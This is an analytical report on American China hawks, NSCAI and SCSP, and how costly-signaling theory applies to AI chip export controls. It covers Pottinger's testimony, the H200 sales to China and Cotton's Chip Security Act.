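# China hawks in Congress and think tanks on AI competition and signaling resolve

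## Who the China hawks are and what it means to signal resolve

American policymakers who want the United States to lead in artificial intelligence also have to consider how China's government interprets the effort. They can try to reassure Beijing that the United States does not intend to attack or dominate China, or they can try to show that the United States is determined to win. Political scientists call the second approach signaling resolve, which means acting so that a rival concludes one will accept losses rather than give way. China hawks, who see China's government as a hostile rival and favor pressure over accommodation, want Washington to show determination, although they seldom use the term and speak mostly of winning.

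The choice matters more as AI grows more capable. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work; superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field. A country that reached either one well before others might be able to design new weapons or cripple an enemy's computer networks, and other governments might fear for their survival. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, base their case for reassurance on that fear. They doubt that an AI lead would free the United States from the threat of nuclear retaliation, but a government that believed this was possible could be tempted to attack first. They answer the objection that reassurance is a gift to adversaries by saying that its purpose is American safety, and that American planners during the Cold War sometimes arranged nuclear forces for stability rather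 than to win a nuclear war. Hawks worry more that China will take the lead, or that its leaders will read American caution as weakness.

### The hawks and their neighbors

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on AI and defense. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it until it closed in 2021, some months after delivering its final report. Schmidt then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private nonprofit that continues the commission's work. The term "hawk" is slightly imprecise for the commission, which was a bipartisan panel of technologists and former officials.

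The label fits Matt Pottinger better. A former journalist in China, he was deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration from 2019 to 2021 and now chairs the China program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas since 2015, chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, entered the Senate in 2019. Both senators have introduced bills to keep American AI technology from China, and Hawley's would decouple the two economies in AI by cutting trade, investment and research ties.

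Most of the hawks' proposals concern compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, which comes mainly from specialized chips. Their main tool is export controls, which are government limits on selling listed goods to listed countries. Here the goods are advanced chips and the machines that make them. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, Pottinger (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on January 14, 2026 that a shortage of advanced chips was the main obstacle keeping China from overtaking the United States. He was protesting the government's decision that month to let the American company Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful AI chip, to China.

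Jon Finer, President Biden's principal deputy national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, testified beside Pottinger and largely agreed with him. The two had worked down the hall from each other years earlier as reporters in Hong Kong. Finer (2026), in *Written Statement of Jon Finer*, credited the first Trump administration with starting the chip controls, defended the Biden administration's expansion of them, and called compute the most important advantage the United States had left. A third witness, the conservative economist Oren Cass, told the committee that denying adversaries advanced compute was a matter of national security, then said he had copied that line word for word from the Trump administration.

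Someone can support chip controls, then, without being a hawk. Finer said he was not calling for zero-sum competition or wholesale decoupling, and he spoke of global problems that need both countries' efforts. That leaves room for managed competition, in which the two sides limit their rivalry through talks and agreed rules and do not aim for final victory. Talk of a race also reveals little about a politician's policy. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* reports that Republicans have invoked the race to argue for lighter regulation and more coal power, while Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, invoked it to attack the administration's chip sales. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, said he worried that the phrase had become commonplace and asked what strategies lay behind it.

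### Two models of rivalry

Whether a show of determination makes a rival behave better is an old question. The standard framing comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), which contrasts two accounts of how governments blunder into war.

In the deterrence model, weakness invites aggression, so standing firm from the start is safer than making concessions. One government makes a concession, hoping to satisfy its rival, but the rival concludes that its threats worked and demands more. When the first government finally stands firm, the rival assumes it is bluffing, pushes too far, and starts a war that neither wanted.

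In the spiral model, by contrast, one government threatens or punishes its rival, expecting it to comply, but the rival becomes frightened or offended and arms itself. The first government decides that its punishment was too mild and increases it. Two countries with small differences can end up in a serious confrontation when conciliation would have been safer.

In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe, so both arm. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* distinguishes this kind of spiral from those that grow out of misperception, because a government in a security dilemma may know that its defenses alarm its neighbors and build them anyway. In AI competition, better explanations of American aims might calm a Chinese government that had misread them, but would do less for one that understood them and still feared what American AI could do.

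The same event can fit either model. Finer reported that Chinese officials had gradually moved American technology restrictions to the top of their list of grievances, alongside Taiwan, and took this as perhaps the best sign that the controls were working. An analyst using the spiral model would see a frightened rival with a new reason to arm. The complaints show that the controls hurt China, but not how it will respond.

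MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout on Jervis's chapter, offers several tests for telling the two situations apart. Firmness works best against an aggressor that knows it is one, since such a state is only probing for weakness. Concessions are riskier when the other state is strong, because it will conclude that its threats produced them. They are also riskier when the thing conceded makes it easier for that state to take more. They are less risky when the other state sincerely believes its claims are legitimate.

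The tests give mixed results when applied to chips. China is strong, and compute seems to be an asset whose advantages compound. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said of AI that "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026). Those points favor the hawks. But Chinese leaders can hardly think it illegitimate to want advanced computers, and whether China is an aggressor with aims beyond those it declares is exactly what hawks and their critics dispute. Jervis himself did not think every rivalry was a spiral. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls his astonishment on realizing that Jervis had concluded that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War.

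### What makes a signal believable

Both models assume that governments can tell what other governments intend, but often they cannot. Any president can say that the United States will never give way on AI, and one who privately expects to give way has every reason to say it too. The usual remedy is a costly signal, an act with drawbacks that a less determined government would not accept.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a government can signal resolve. It sinks costs when it spends money at the outset that it cannot recover. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it backs down, typically by making a public promise that voters or allies would punish it for breaking. Mobilizing troops is the standard example of sinking costs, though Fearon warned that pure cases are rare, and mobilization usually ties hands as well. In his model,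 leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but they run a higher risk of war because a government that cannot back down may have to fight.

For a sunk cost, the test of a signal is simple. Suppose that an irresolute government would gain *I* if its rival believed it resolute, that a resolute government would gain *R* from the same belief, and that the signal costs either of them *C*. The signal separates the two only if

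*I* < *C* < *R*.

To signal resolve credibly, a government has to give up more than an irresolute government would gain from sending the same signal, or the irresolute one will bluff. But if the sacrifice is larger than what a resolute government would gain, even that government won't bother to signal.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Beijing is pressing Washington for chips and will stop if it decides that Washington is resolute. A resolute American government, which cares a great deal about keeping its lead, would gain 10 if Beijing stopped. An irresolute one, which half expects to sell the chips in the end, would gain 4. Either government can give a speech, which would lose it 0.1, or refuse chip sales worth various amounts.

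| Act (all figures invented) | Cost | Net gain if resolute | Net gain if irresolute | What Beijing learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a speech | 0.1 | 9.9 | 3.9 | Nothing; either would do it |
| Forgo a few chip sales | 3 | 7 | 1 | Nothing; either would do it |
| Forgo many chip sales | 6 | 4 | −2 | The government is resolute |
| Forgo all trade in chips | 12 | −2 | −8 | Neither would do it |

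The net gains assume that Beijing believes the signal. Only the refusal that costs 6 gives it good reason to.

A speech can be more credible if it ties the speaker's hands. Suppose the president vows never to sell the chips, and voters and allies would impose a penalty of 6 for breaking the vow. A resolute government never incurs the penalty, because it never sells. An irresolute one would lose more from its eventual retreat than the 4 it gained from the bluff. The vow is still easy to make, but the penalty for breaking it makes it credible.

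Real chip sales are less clear-cut than the table. MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China* reported that the United States would take 25 percent of the profits under the terms President Trump described for the H200. Refusing a sale would cost the government some money, but most of the loss would fall on Nvidia. And an official who thinks the chips would strengthen China's military sees little sacrifice in withholding them. Beijing may then learn more from the refusal about how dangerous Washington thinks the chips are than about how much Washington would endure in another dispute.

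Experiments give the theory partial support. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) found that for both sunk costs and tied hands, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a costless one, and credibility rose sharply only when the cost was high. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament. Both kinds of signal raised the legislators' estimates of another country's resolve, but how credible they found a signal depended on their own outlook on foreign policy. Israeli legislators differ greatly from the Chinese Politburo, so the result applies only loosely there, but it gives a reason to doubt that a signal means the same thing to everyone who receives it.

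### Why reassurance is harder

The same arithmetic shows why reassurance is hard. Suppose the United States is on its way to an overwhelming lead in AI and, again with invented numbers, that a restrained American government would gain 10 if China trusted it and did not attack. A government that secretly planned to dominate China would gain the same 10, plus perhaps 20 more because China's trust would let it carry out the plan. The aggressive government would therefore accept any sunk cost that the restrained one would accept to earn trust, so a sunk cost can't show China which government it faces. Patell and Guest reach this conclusion with a formal model. They see more promise in penalties that the United States would suffer only if it broke its word, such as losing assets held by a third party, though an overwhelming lead might make even large penalties look small.

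They also think a more realistic case is easier to handle. If Chinese leaders are unsure that such a lead is possible, or that the United States would abuse it, modest steps might be enough to keep them from attacking.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that states find it harder to signal good intentions than resolve. A rising state may be friendly only because it is still weak, so its friendliness is little evidence of how it will act later, but its threats become more believable as it grows stronger. Yoder's example is China, which struggled to reassure Americans in the early 2000s because even a hostile China would have cooperated while it was rising. If AI makes the United States much stronger, Chinese leaders could doubt American promises for the same reason.

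Resolve is easier to convey, but conveying it will not necessarily restrain China, so this helps the hawks less than it might seem. In the spiral model, threats do damage because the rival believes them. Threats also need some reassurance to work, a point Yoder takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to obey "stop or I'll shoot." Chinese leaders would likewise have no reason to give way if they thought that Washington meant to hold China down whatever they did.

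### More capability, or a different belief

When hawks speak of winning, they often mean both having more capability than China and changing what China's leaders believe. A policy can achieve either aim without the other. A secret breakthrough in an American laboratory would add to capability, but Beijing would not know about it. A president could show determination by refusing, at some expense, to sell a chip that Chinese firms could already match, but this would not improve American capability relative to China's.

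Pottinger moves from one aim to the other within a few lines. He recalls that the United States "rattled" the Soviets in the 1980s merely by researching missile defense under Reagan's Star Wars program, which is a claim about Soviet thinking. He then says that the United States now has a real advantage in hardware, and that Beijing is welcome to spend vast sums on chips and still come second. This second argument is about capability. It works even if Beijing never changes its mind, and Pottinger seems to expect China to keep spending.

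The two aims call for different evidence. Chip output and the performance of Chinese models are evidence of capability. Evidence of beliefs comes from what Chinese leaders say and do, and those beliefs may not match the facts. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers expect from AGI, whether or not they are right. Washington also does not control everything that Beijing treats as a message. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American state power, although it was built by DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google.

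## The case for organizing the nation to win: the National Security Commission on AI and the Special Competitive Studies Project

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) produced the fullest early plan for beating China in AI, and the plan dealt mostly with the United States. It called on Washington to spend more, hire better and put someone in charge. Most of its proposals would add to American capability whether or not they impressed Beijing. The commission's successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), kept much of that program but said more about deterrence and victory.

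### The warning of 2021

Congress created NSCAI in the annual defense act, which President Trump signed on August 13, 2018. Congress asked for a report within six months, according to *Defense Authorization Act Creates New “Commission on AI”* (2018), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The commissioners took about two years longer, but they sent recommendations in the meantime, and NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report notes that Congress had already adopted some of them.

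Congress and the executive branch nominated the commission's 15 members. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, served as vice chair under Schmidt. Other members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google, so several commissioners worked for companies that stood to gain from the federal spending they recommended. When the commission approved its final report in March 2021, Work said this was no time for "incremental toggles to federal research budgets", as Defense One (2021) reported.

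In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work told Congress that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications. NSCAI's *Final Report* added that China could overtake the United States within a decade if trends did not change. The commissioners acknowledged that the leading indexes still put the United States ahead, but they were more worried about the trend. They thought speed mattered because advances in AI build on one another and the first mover gains an advantage.

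They blamed much of the trouble on poor organization. China had AI plans for its ministries, universities and companies. American officials championed AI leadership in speeches but had committed few resources to it, and no strategy coordinated their separate efforts.

### What the commission wanted

Separate White House councils handled security, economics and science, and disputes among them could go to the president. The commission proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council to settle these disputes and write a national technology strategy. The vice president would chair it, and a new presidential assistant would run it day to day.

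NSCAI wanted Congress to double non-defense funding for AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies a starting point of about $1 billion in 2021. Schmidt and Work called their $40 billion research proposal "a modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow.

The National Security Commission on AI considered the shortage of skilled people the government's worst AI problem. Its proposals included a Digital Service Academy to train civil servants, a civilian reserve of technologists, thousands of new fellowships, and easier access to visas and green cards for highly skilled immigrants.

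Schmidt and Work warned that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. They suggested spending perhaps $35 billion to revive American chip manufacturing. The commission also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip technology. Subsidies alone could not guarantee that lead, because it also depends on China's progress, so the commission proposed working with allies to control exports of the machines that make advanced chips. Washington took that idea much further from 2022.

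Finally, the armed forces and intelligence agencies were to be "AI-ready" by 2025. For the Pentagon, this meant shared digital infrastructure, a workforce that could use it, faster purchasing and new ways of fighting. It also meant giving up older weapons poorly suited to AI-enabled war.

Little of this would work as a costly signal of resolve. Laboratories and chip plants bring benefits at home, so even a government unwilling to confront China might build them. The commission argued for them on grounds of American security and prosperity, and that argument holds even if Chinese leaders infer nothing about American resolve.

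### Competing without cutting ties

The commission preferred "targeted disentanglement" in a few sensitive sectors to decoupling. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the ninth chapter of the report, names two prerequisites for winning: White House leadership and principles for continued cooperation with competitors. American and Chinese researchers, suppliers and investors had deep ties that often benefited both sides, and the commissioners thought severing them abruptly could be costly for Americans. They also worried about how to protect the American lead in hardware without suffocating American chip companies that relied on sales in competitors' markets.

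The same chapter proposes a regular, high-level dialogue with China on science and technology. The two governments would look for ways to work together on issues such as climate change and disaster relief, and would raise complaints about particular uses of technology.

The commissioners came closest to reassuring rivals when they wrote about nuclear weapons. In NSCAI's fourth chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, they asked the United States to declare publicly that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China for the same pledge. They hoped the declaration would ease rivals' fears of a surprise American strike using AI.

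The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify such pledges but thought the pledges could still help. They likened the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, but what they described is closer to what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other, so even an unverifiable promise may be worth something. Such a promise is worth little in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by cheating even if it is certain that the other will behave. Which game the nuclear powers are playing depends on whether any of them sees an advantage in automating a launch. The commission conceded that some might, for instance if leaders trusted machines more than their own officers to carry out the order.

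Other proposals in the chapter follow Cold War precedents. The commission wanted a strategic security dialogue with China, which had resisted one for nearly a decade, and an agreement on encounters between autonomous military systems, similar to the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. It was even willing to consider sharing some safeguards with Russia and China, as the United States had shared technology with the Soviet Union in the 1970s to prevent the unauthorized arming of nuclear weapons.

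The commission did not support a ban on autonomous weapons because governments had not agreed on a definition, inspectors could not check compliance without seeing the weapons' code, and the commission expected Russia and China to break any promises. Noel Sharkey, a spokesman for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, called the report "shocking and frightening" in BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats* and said it could spread weapons that select whom to kill. The commission answered that properly tested weapons, used on a human commander's authority, can comply with the laws of war. That answer addresses the legality of American weapons better than their spread, and the commissioners themselves feared that unchecked use worldwide could lead to unintended escalation.

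### From one commission to a standing project

Several of NSCAI's leaders followed Schmidt to SCSP. Work joined the board, and Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director, became chief executive. They had concluded that AI was too narrow a subject because biotechnology, energy and manufacturing could also decide the contest.

SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022) starts from the premise that rivalry with China is the defining feature of world politics and that technology is at its center. SCSP expected the outcome to be clear by the end of the decade and thought the United States could lose. In its account of defeat, China captures trillions of dollars from new industries, American allies that depend on Chinese networks do not dare to oppose Beijing in a crisis, and China annexes Taiwan. The report's chapter *A Competitiveness Agenda* sets six challenges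 meant to prevent this.

| Challenge | What SCSP proposed |
|---|---|
| Innovation | A public-private process for spotting important technologies early and funding them |
| Economy | An industrial strategy to rebuild critical manufacturing, train workers and counter China's trade practices |
| AI governance | Rules for each sector, mainly through existing agencies, with most attention to high-stakes uses |
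| Foreign policy | Trusted digital networks that other countries would choose over China's |
| Defense | "Offset-X", a plan to get around China's military advances with dispersed forces, better software and teams of people and machines |
| Intelligence | Spy agencies that use new technology themselves and track it abroad |

The foreign policy challenge included building a new relationship with China to limit the risk of escalation. On defense, SCSP worried that China's military progress had raised doubts about whether the United States could keep its commitments, and that rivals might be tempted to attack. Although this concern was about what rivals believe, SCSP proposed improving military capability, assuming that better forces would remove the doubt.

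### The NSC-68 model

SCSP's next major report, *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024), took its purpose and structure from a more combative model, NSC-68, one of the defining documents of the Cold War. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and the communists won power in China in 1949, President Truman ordered a review of strategy. A committee under Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, delivered NSC-68 in April 1950. The committee described a world split between two irreconcilable ideologies, concluded that the Soviets sought to dominate it, and called for a military buildup and a global policy of containment. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, later wrote that NSC-68's purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" so that the president could make a decision and have it carried out.

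NSC-68 was a paper for officials in Washington and stayed classified for 25 years, so it could not signal anything to Moscow, although the buildup that followed could. SCSP published its version, so Chinese officials can read that an influential American group calls the contest "existential" and wants "strategic victory".

Nitze's committee hoped that Western strength would convince Soviet leaders that their assumptions were false and eventually change the Soviet system from within. SCSP has a more modest goal, though one still far from managed competition. It doubts that China's economic troubles will bring down the Communist Party, and it defines success as a world in which democracies are the richest and most inventive countries, have safe supply chains, and deter attack with their technology. It would contain those who try to weaken the international order, discredit their ideas, and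 restrict their access to the order's benefits.

NSC-68 weighed four options: continuing existing policy, isolation, war, and a rapid buildup. SCSP kept all of them except war. Like Nitze, it favors mobilizing the strength of the "free world".

SCSP argued that weakness invites aggression and that American deterrence had eroded in Asia, Europe and the Middle East. It said that "handwringing" would not intimidate adversaries and that constantly rehearsing the risks of escalation was counterproductive. Its main evidence was Russia's invasion of Ukraine, attacks by Iran and its allies, and Chinese pressure on Taiwan and the Philippines. These events suggest that American threats had failed to stop several governments, but they are weak evidence of how China would respond to an American push in AI. SCSP also warned that economic and demographic strain could make China more aggressive abroad.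 If so, a strategy that adds to the strain could increase that aggression.

As SCSP acknowledged, the Cold War comparison is also limited because China is far more integrated into the world economy than the Soviet Union was. Containing China would therefore disrupt much more trade, as NSCAI had recognized when it advised against severing ties.

SCSP also urged the United States to develop and deploy AGI and not to let its risks dominate the discussion. Schmidt returned to the dangers of such a contest in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote in 2025.

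### What became of the recommendations

Lawmakers put 19 of NSCAI's recommendations into the 2021 defense act, a former commission spokesperson told The Batch for *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*. The recommendations came from the commission's earlier reports and ranged from testing recruits' computational thinking to funding non-defense research. The State Department later formed a cyberspace bureau, which the spokesperson also attributed to the commission.

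The chip proposal fared best. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, slightly more than the commission had suggested, although the idea already had backers in Congress. Research funding fell far short of its target, and federal spending on civilian AI research was still only a few billion dollars a year in the mid-2020s. On immigration, the government moved away from the commission's advice in September 2025, when President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use.

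The proposed council did not exist by mid-2025, when GAO, Congress's audit office, counted ten executive branch groups with a role in overseeing or advising on federal AI. But in January 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the White House was coordinating the administration's AI Action Plan across the government. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, the priorities he named were removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. The commission had put much more weight on public spending.

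One of its more conciliatory ideas made progress in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Pentagon seems to have missed the 2025 readiness goal, at least for widespread use. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said that 80,000 of its people were using commercial AI tools in December 2025, about 2 percent of a workforce of 3.5 million. By June 2026 the number had risen to 1.5 million, or 43 percent, according to *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026). These counts are a crude measure of readiness because they leave out AI built into weapons and include staff who use a chatbot to draft reports to Congress, a task that Michael said now takes 5 hours instead of 200.

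Since its first reports, SCSP has described the years to 2030 as the critical window, and it wants the country "organized to win" within it. Its reports from 2025 and 2026 cover spying, fusion energy, electric vehicles and the spread of American AI abroad. In March 2026 it set up a commission on robotics in manufacturing, which Bajraktari leads with Senators Ted Budd, a Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat (SCSP, 2026). The commission follows the old method, in which a bipartisan panel looks for an American weakness and proposes a national program to fix it.

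### A race without a finish line

It is not obvious that the AI race will end, as races normally do. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that if American laboratories reached superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably follow closely, much as the United States failed to keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. There would be no reward for getting there first unless the leading country gained a decisive advantage at once.

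NSCAI had partly anticipated this. It opened its report by denying that the contest resembles the race to the moon, and its goal for chips was to stay two generations ahead, a lead the United States would have to keep renewing. Even without a finish line, falling behind could be dangerous, and a temporary lead could be valuable if each advance speeds up the next. This is a good reason to invest but a weaker reason to talk of victory, because a country that must stay ahead indefinitely can never tell its rival that its lead is large enough. Chinese leaders who read the goal that way would expect American pressure to continue whatever they did.

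## The case for denying China American technology: Pottinger, Cotton and Hawley

The National Security Commission on AI wanted to loosen technology ties with China in only a few sensitive sectors. Matt Pottinger, Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley would all deny China more technology than the commission would, but they disagree about how much. Pottinger wants to stop China from making, buying or renting advanced computing power. Cotton wants to track American chips, partly so that the United States can safely sell more of them to other countries. Hawley proposed almost complete decoupling from China in AI. He also wants to regulate American AI companies, though many Republicans fear that regulation would help China catch up.

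### Pottinger on China's chip shortage

In his January testimony, Pottinger said nobody would seriously debate selling China the propulsion systems that keep American nuclear submarines quiet. He thought selling it H200 chips was comparable. He said the chips would help China improve its nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, drones and surveillance, and help subsidized Chinese companies take business from American ones.

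He argued that AI leadership depends on engineers, data, electricity, attractive applications and powerful computers. China, he said, was doing well in most of these but could not make advanced chips in large numbers. He quoted Chinese specialists who agreed. Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave China at most a 20 percent chance of having the world's leading AI company within five years, because of the gap in compute. Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu AI, said the gap might be widening. Their statements carry some weight because they had no obvious wish to flatter the United States, though engineers who want more chips also have a reason to stress the shortage.

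Pottinger's most striking figures came from Chris McGuire, a former American official. McGuire estimated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. These figures compare single chips, so Huawei could in principle make up the difference by producing more of them. But if McGuire is right, by 2027 Huawei would have to make 3.4 times as many chips for each American one as it does now (17 divided by 5) to keep the gap in total computing power from growing. McGuire thought Huawei's attempt to substitute quantity for quality was already failing.

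The estimate also leaves out the American chips that China buys, rents or smuggles. That omission helps Pottinger's case, because each American chip is worth more to China when Huawei's chips are worse.

Pottinger then attacked the idea that China would become "addicted" to American chips and stop developing its own. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had used that word in 2025 to defend selling some chips. Pottinger cited Wei Shaojun, a leader of China's semiconductor industry association, who said that China would pursue independence even if it imported Nvidia's products, and that it imported technology to catch up. If so, selling chips gives China compute now without slowing its chip industry, and the United States loses little except revenue by refusing to sell them.

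This argument is about capability, apart from a comparison with Reagan's Star Wars program. But one of Pottinger's recommendations would also affect what Beijing believes. He asked Congress to reverse the H200 decision and create "durable guardrails" so that no one could repeat the mistake. A president who can license chips at will can also offer them in a negotiation, which gives Chinese leaders a reason to keep asking. They would have less reason to ask if the president first had to persuade Congress to change the law.

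### The H200 decision and its results

The United States had restricted chips of this kind since 2022. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales, and in January 2026 the government began to review applications one by one. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips, and the arrangement sent them to China through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

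Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for the change for months. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that he said in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". He has also argued that American restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market at home, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia denies that the Chinese military has bought its chips. The White House says its export controls are the strictest in modern history, and it has tried to stop smugglers from getting Nvidia's more powerful B200 chips to China.

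Beijing then restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. By November about 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports, although several big internet companies had each obtained around 10,000. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 its acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it had stopped shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. In early December Washington was still willing to license H200 sales case by case, but Nvidia was not making any.

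These events support Pottinger's claim that China would not let itself become dependent. They also weaken Huang's warning about Huawei, because Beijing protected its home market after Washington opened it. Huang could reply that Beijing learned from years of American controls not to rely on American suppliers.

But the unsold chips also complicate Pottinger's argument. If a shortage of compute is what keeps China from overtaking the United States, one would expect Beijing to take every chip it could get. Beijing seems to have accepted a slower start in exchange for a stronger chip industry later, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. The H200 sales therefore did less immediate damage than Pottinger feared, mostly because of a decision Beijing could reverse.

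### Cotton's plan to track chips

Export controls do little good if buyers in permitted countries pass the chips on to China. Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make this harder. *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2025) lists the bill's main terms. The Commerce Department would have six months after the bill became law to require a way of verifying the location of every export-controlled AI chip. Exporters would have to tell the department if they learned that someone had diverted or tampered with their products. Commerce and the Pentagon would also study other security features for a year and could require them later.

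Researchers have proposed checking location by timing a chip's replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2

Beijing is about 4,500 kilometers from Singapore. A server in Singapore could not receive a reply from Beijing in less than about 30 milliseconds, so a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds cannot be in Beijing. A slow reply is weaker evidence of a chip's location, because network congestion also causes delays.

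Cotton argued for the bill again in a March 20, 2026, letter to Lutnick, written with Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican. Prosecutors had just charged employees of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. According to the letter, released by the Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2026), the smugglers used hair dryers to peel labels off the real servers and stuck them on dummies to fool auditors. A location check would make that trick harder because a dummy could not respond in place of a missing chip. A smuggler could keep the stolen chip offline, but the lack of a response would give investigators a reason to look for it.

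Location tracking would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips that never leave a permitted country. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said at a hearing on December 3, 2026 that Chinese developers were reportedly remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Cotton said in November that he had warned the administration about both smuggling and remote access.

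The industry's main objection is that tracking would put off foreign customers. In September 2026 trade groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to keep Cotton's bill out of the annual defense act. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that the groups argued that even the impression of growing government control over American technology was harmful, and that the bill would reinforce a belief that American products "cannot be trusted".

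Cotton concedes that "no tool is foolproof" but says tracking would help American companies open new markets. His bill would have the Commerce Department recommend ways to make the controls more flexible and speed up shipments to more countries. It would also require the department to protect confidentiality when it writes the rules. This answers only part of the objection, because tracking may make Washington more willing to license a sale, but a buyer in another country may still not want a chip that reports its location to Americans.

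Nvidia has since weakened the industry's case. On November 30 it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. Three days later, Huang (2026) told the Banking Committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that no company could stop smuggling alone.

Cotton and Huang agree more than their public quarrel suggests. Cotton wrote in his letter that the world's compute "must be built on American technology", and Huang made almost the same demand in his testimony. They disagree about whether China should be one of the customers. Cotton's approach is far from decoupling, and Beijing would learn little about American resolve from it or from the commission's spending plans.

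### What Congress is about to decide

Congressional leaders have agreed to put Cotton's bill and two others in the annual defense act. The table is based on Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months; restrict remote use of advanced chips by Chinese companies; give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips |
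| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from Dutch and Japanese companies, after giving allies 150 days to match American controls |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of Cotton's bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On December 3, Scott gave the last approval the three measures needed. None of them was law as of December 4 because Congress had not yet passed the defense act, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

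Brian Mast, who sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House, wants Congress to review chip sales much as it reviews arms sales. Banks has concentrated on Nvidia's influence. He told Huang at the hearing that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill. Nvidia, with help from the White House, had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure from the previous year's defense act.

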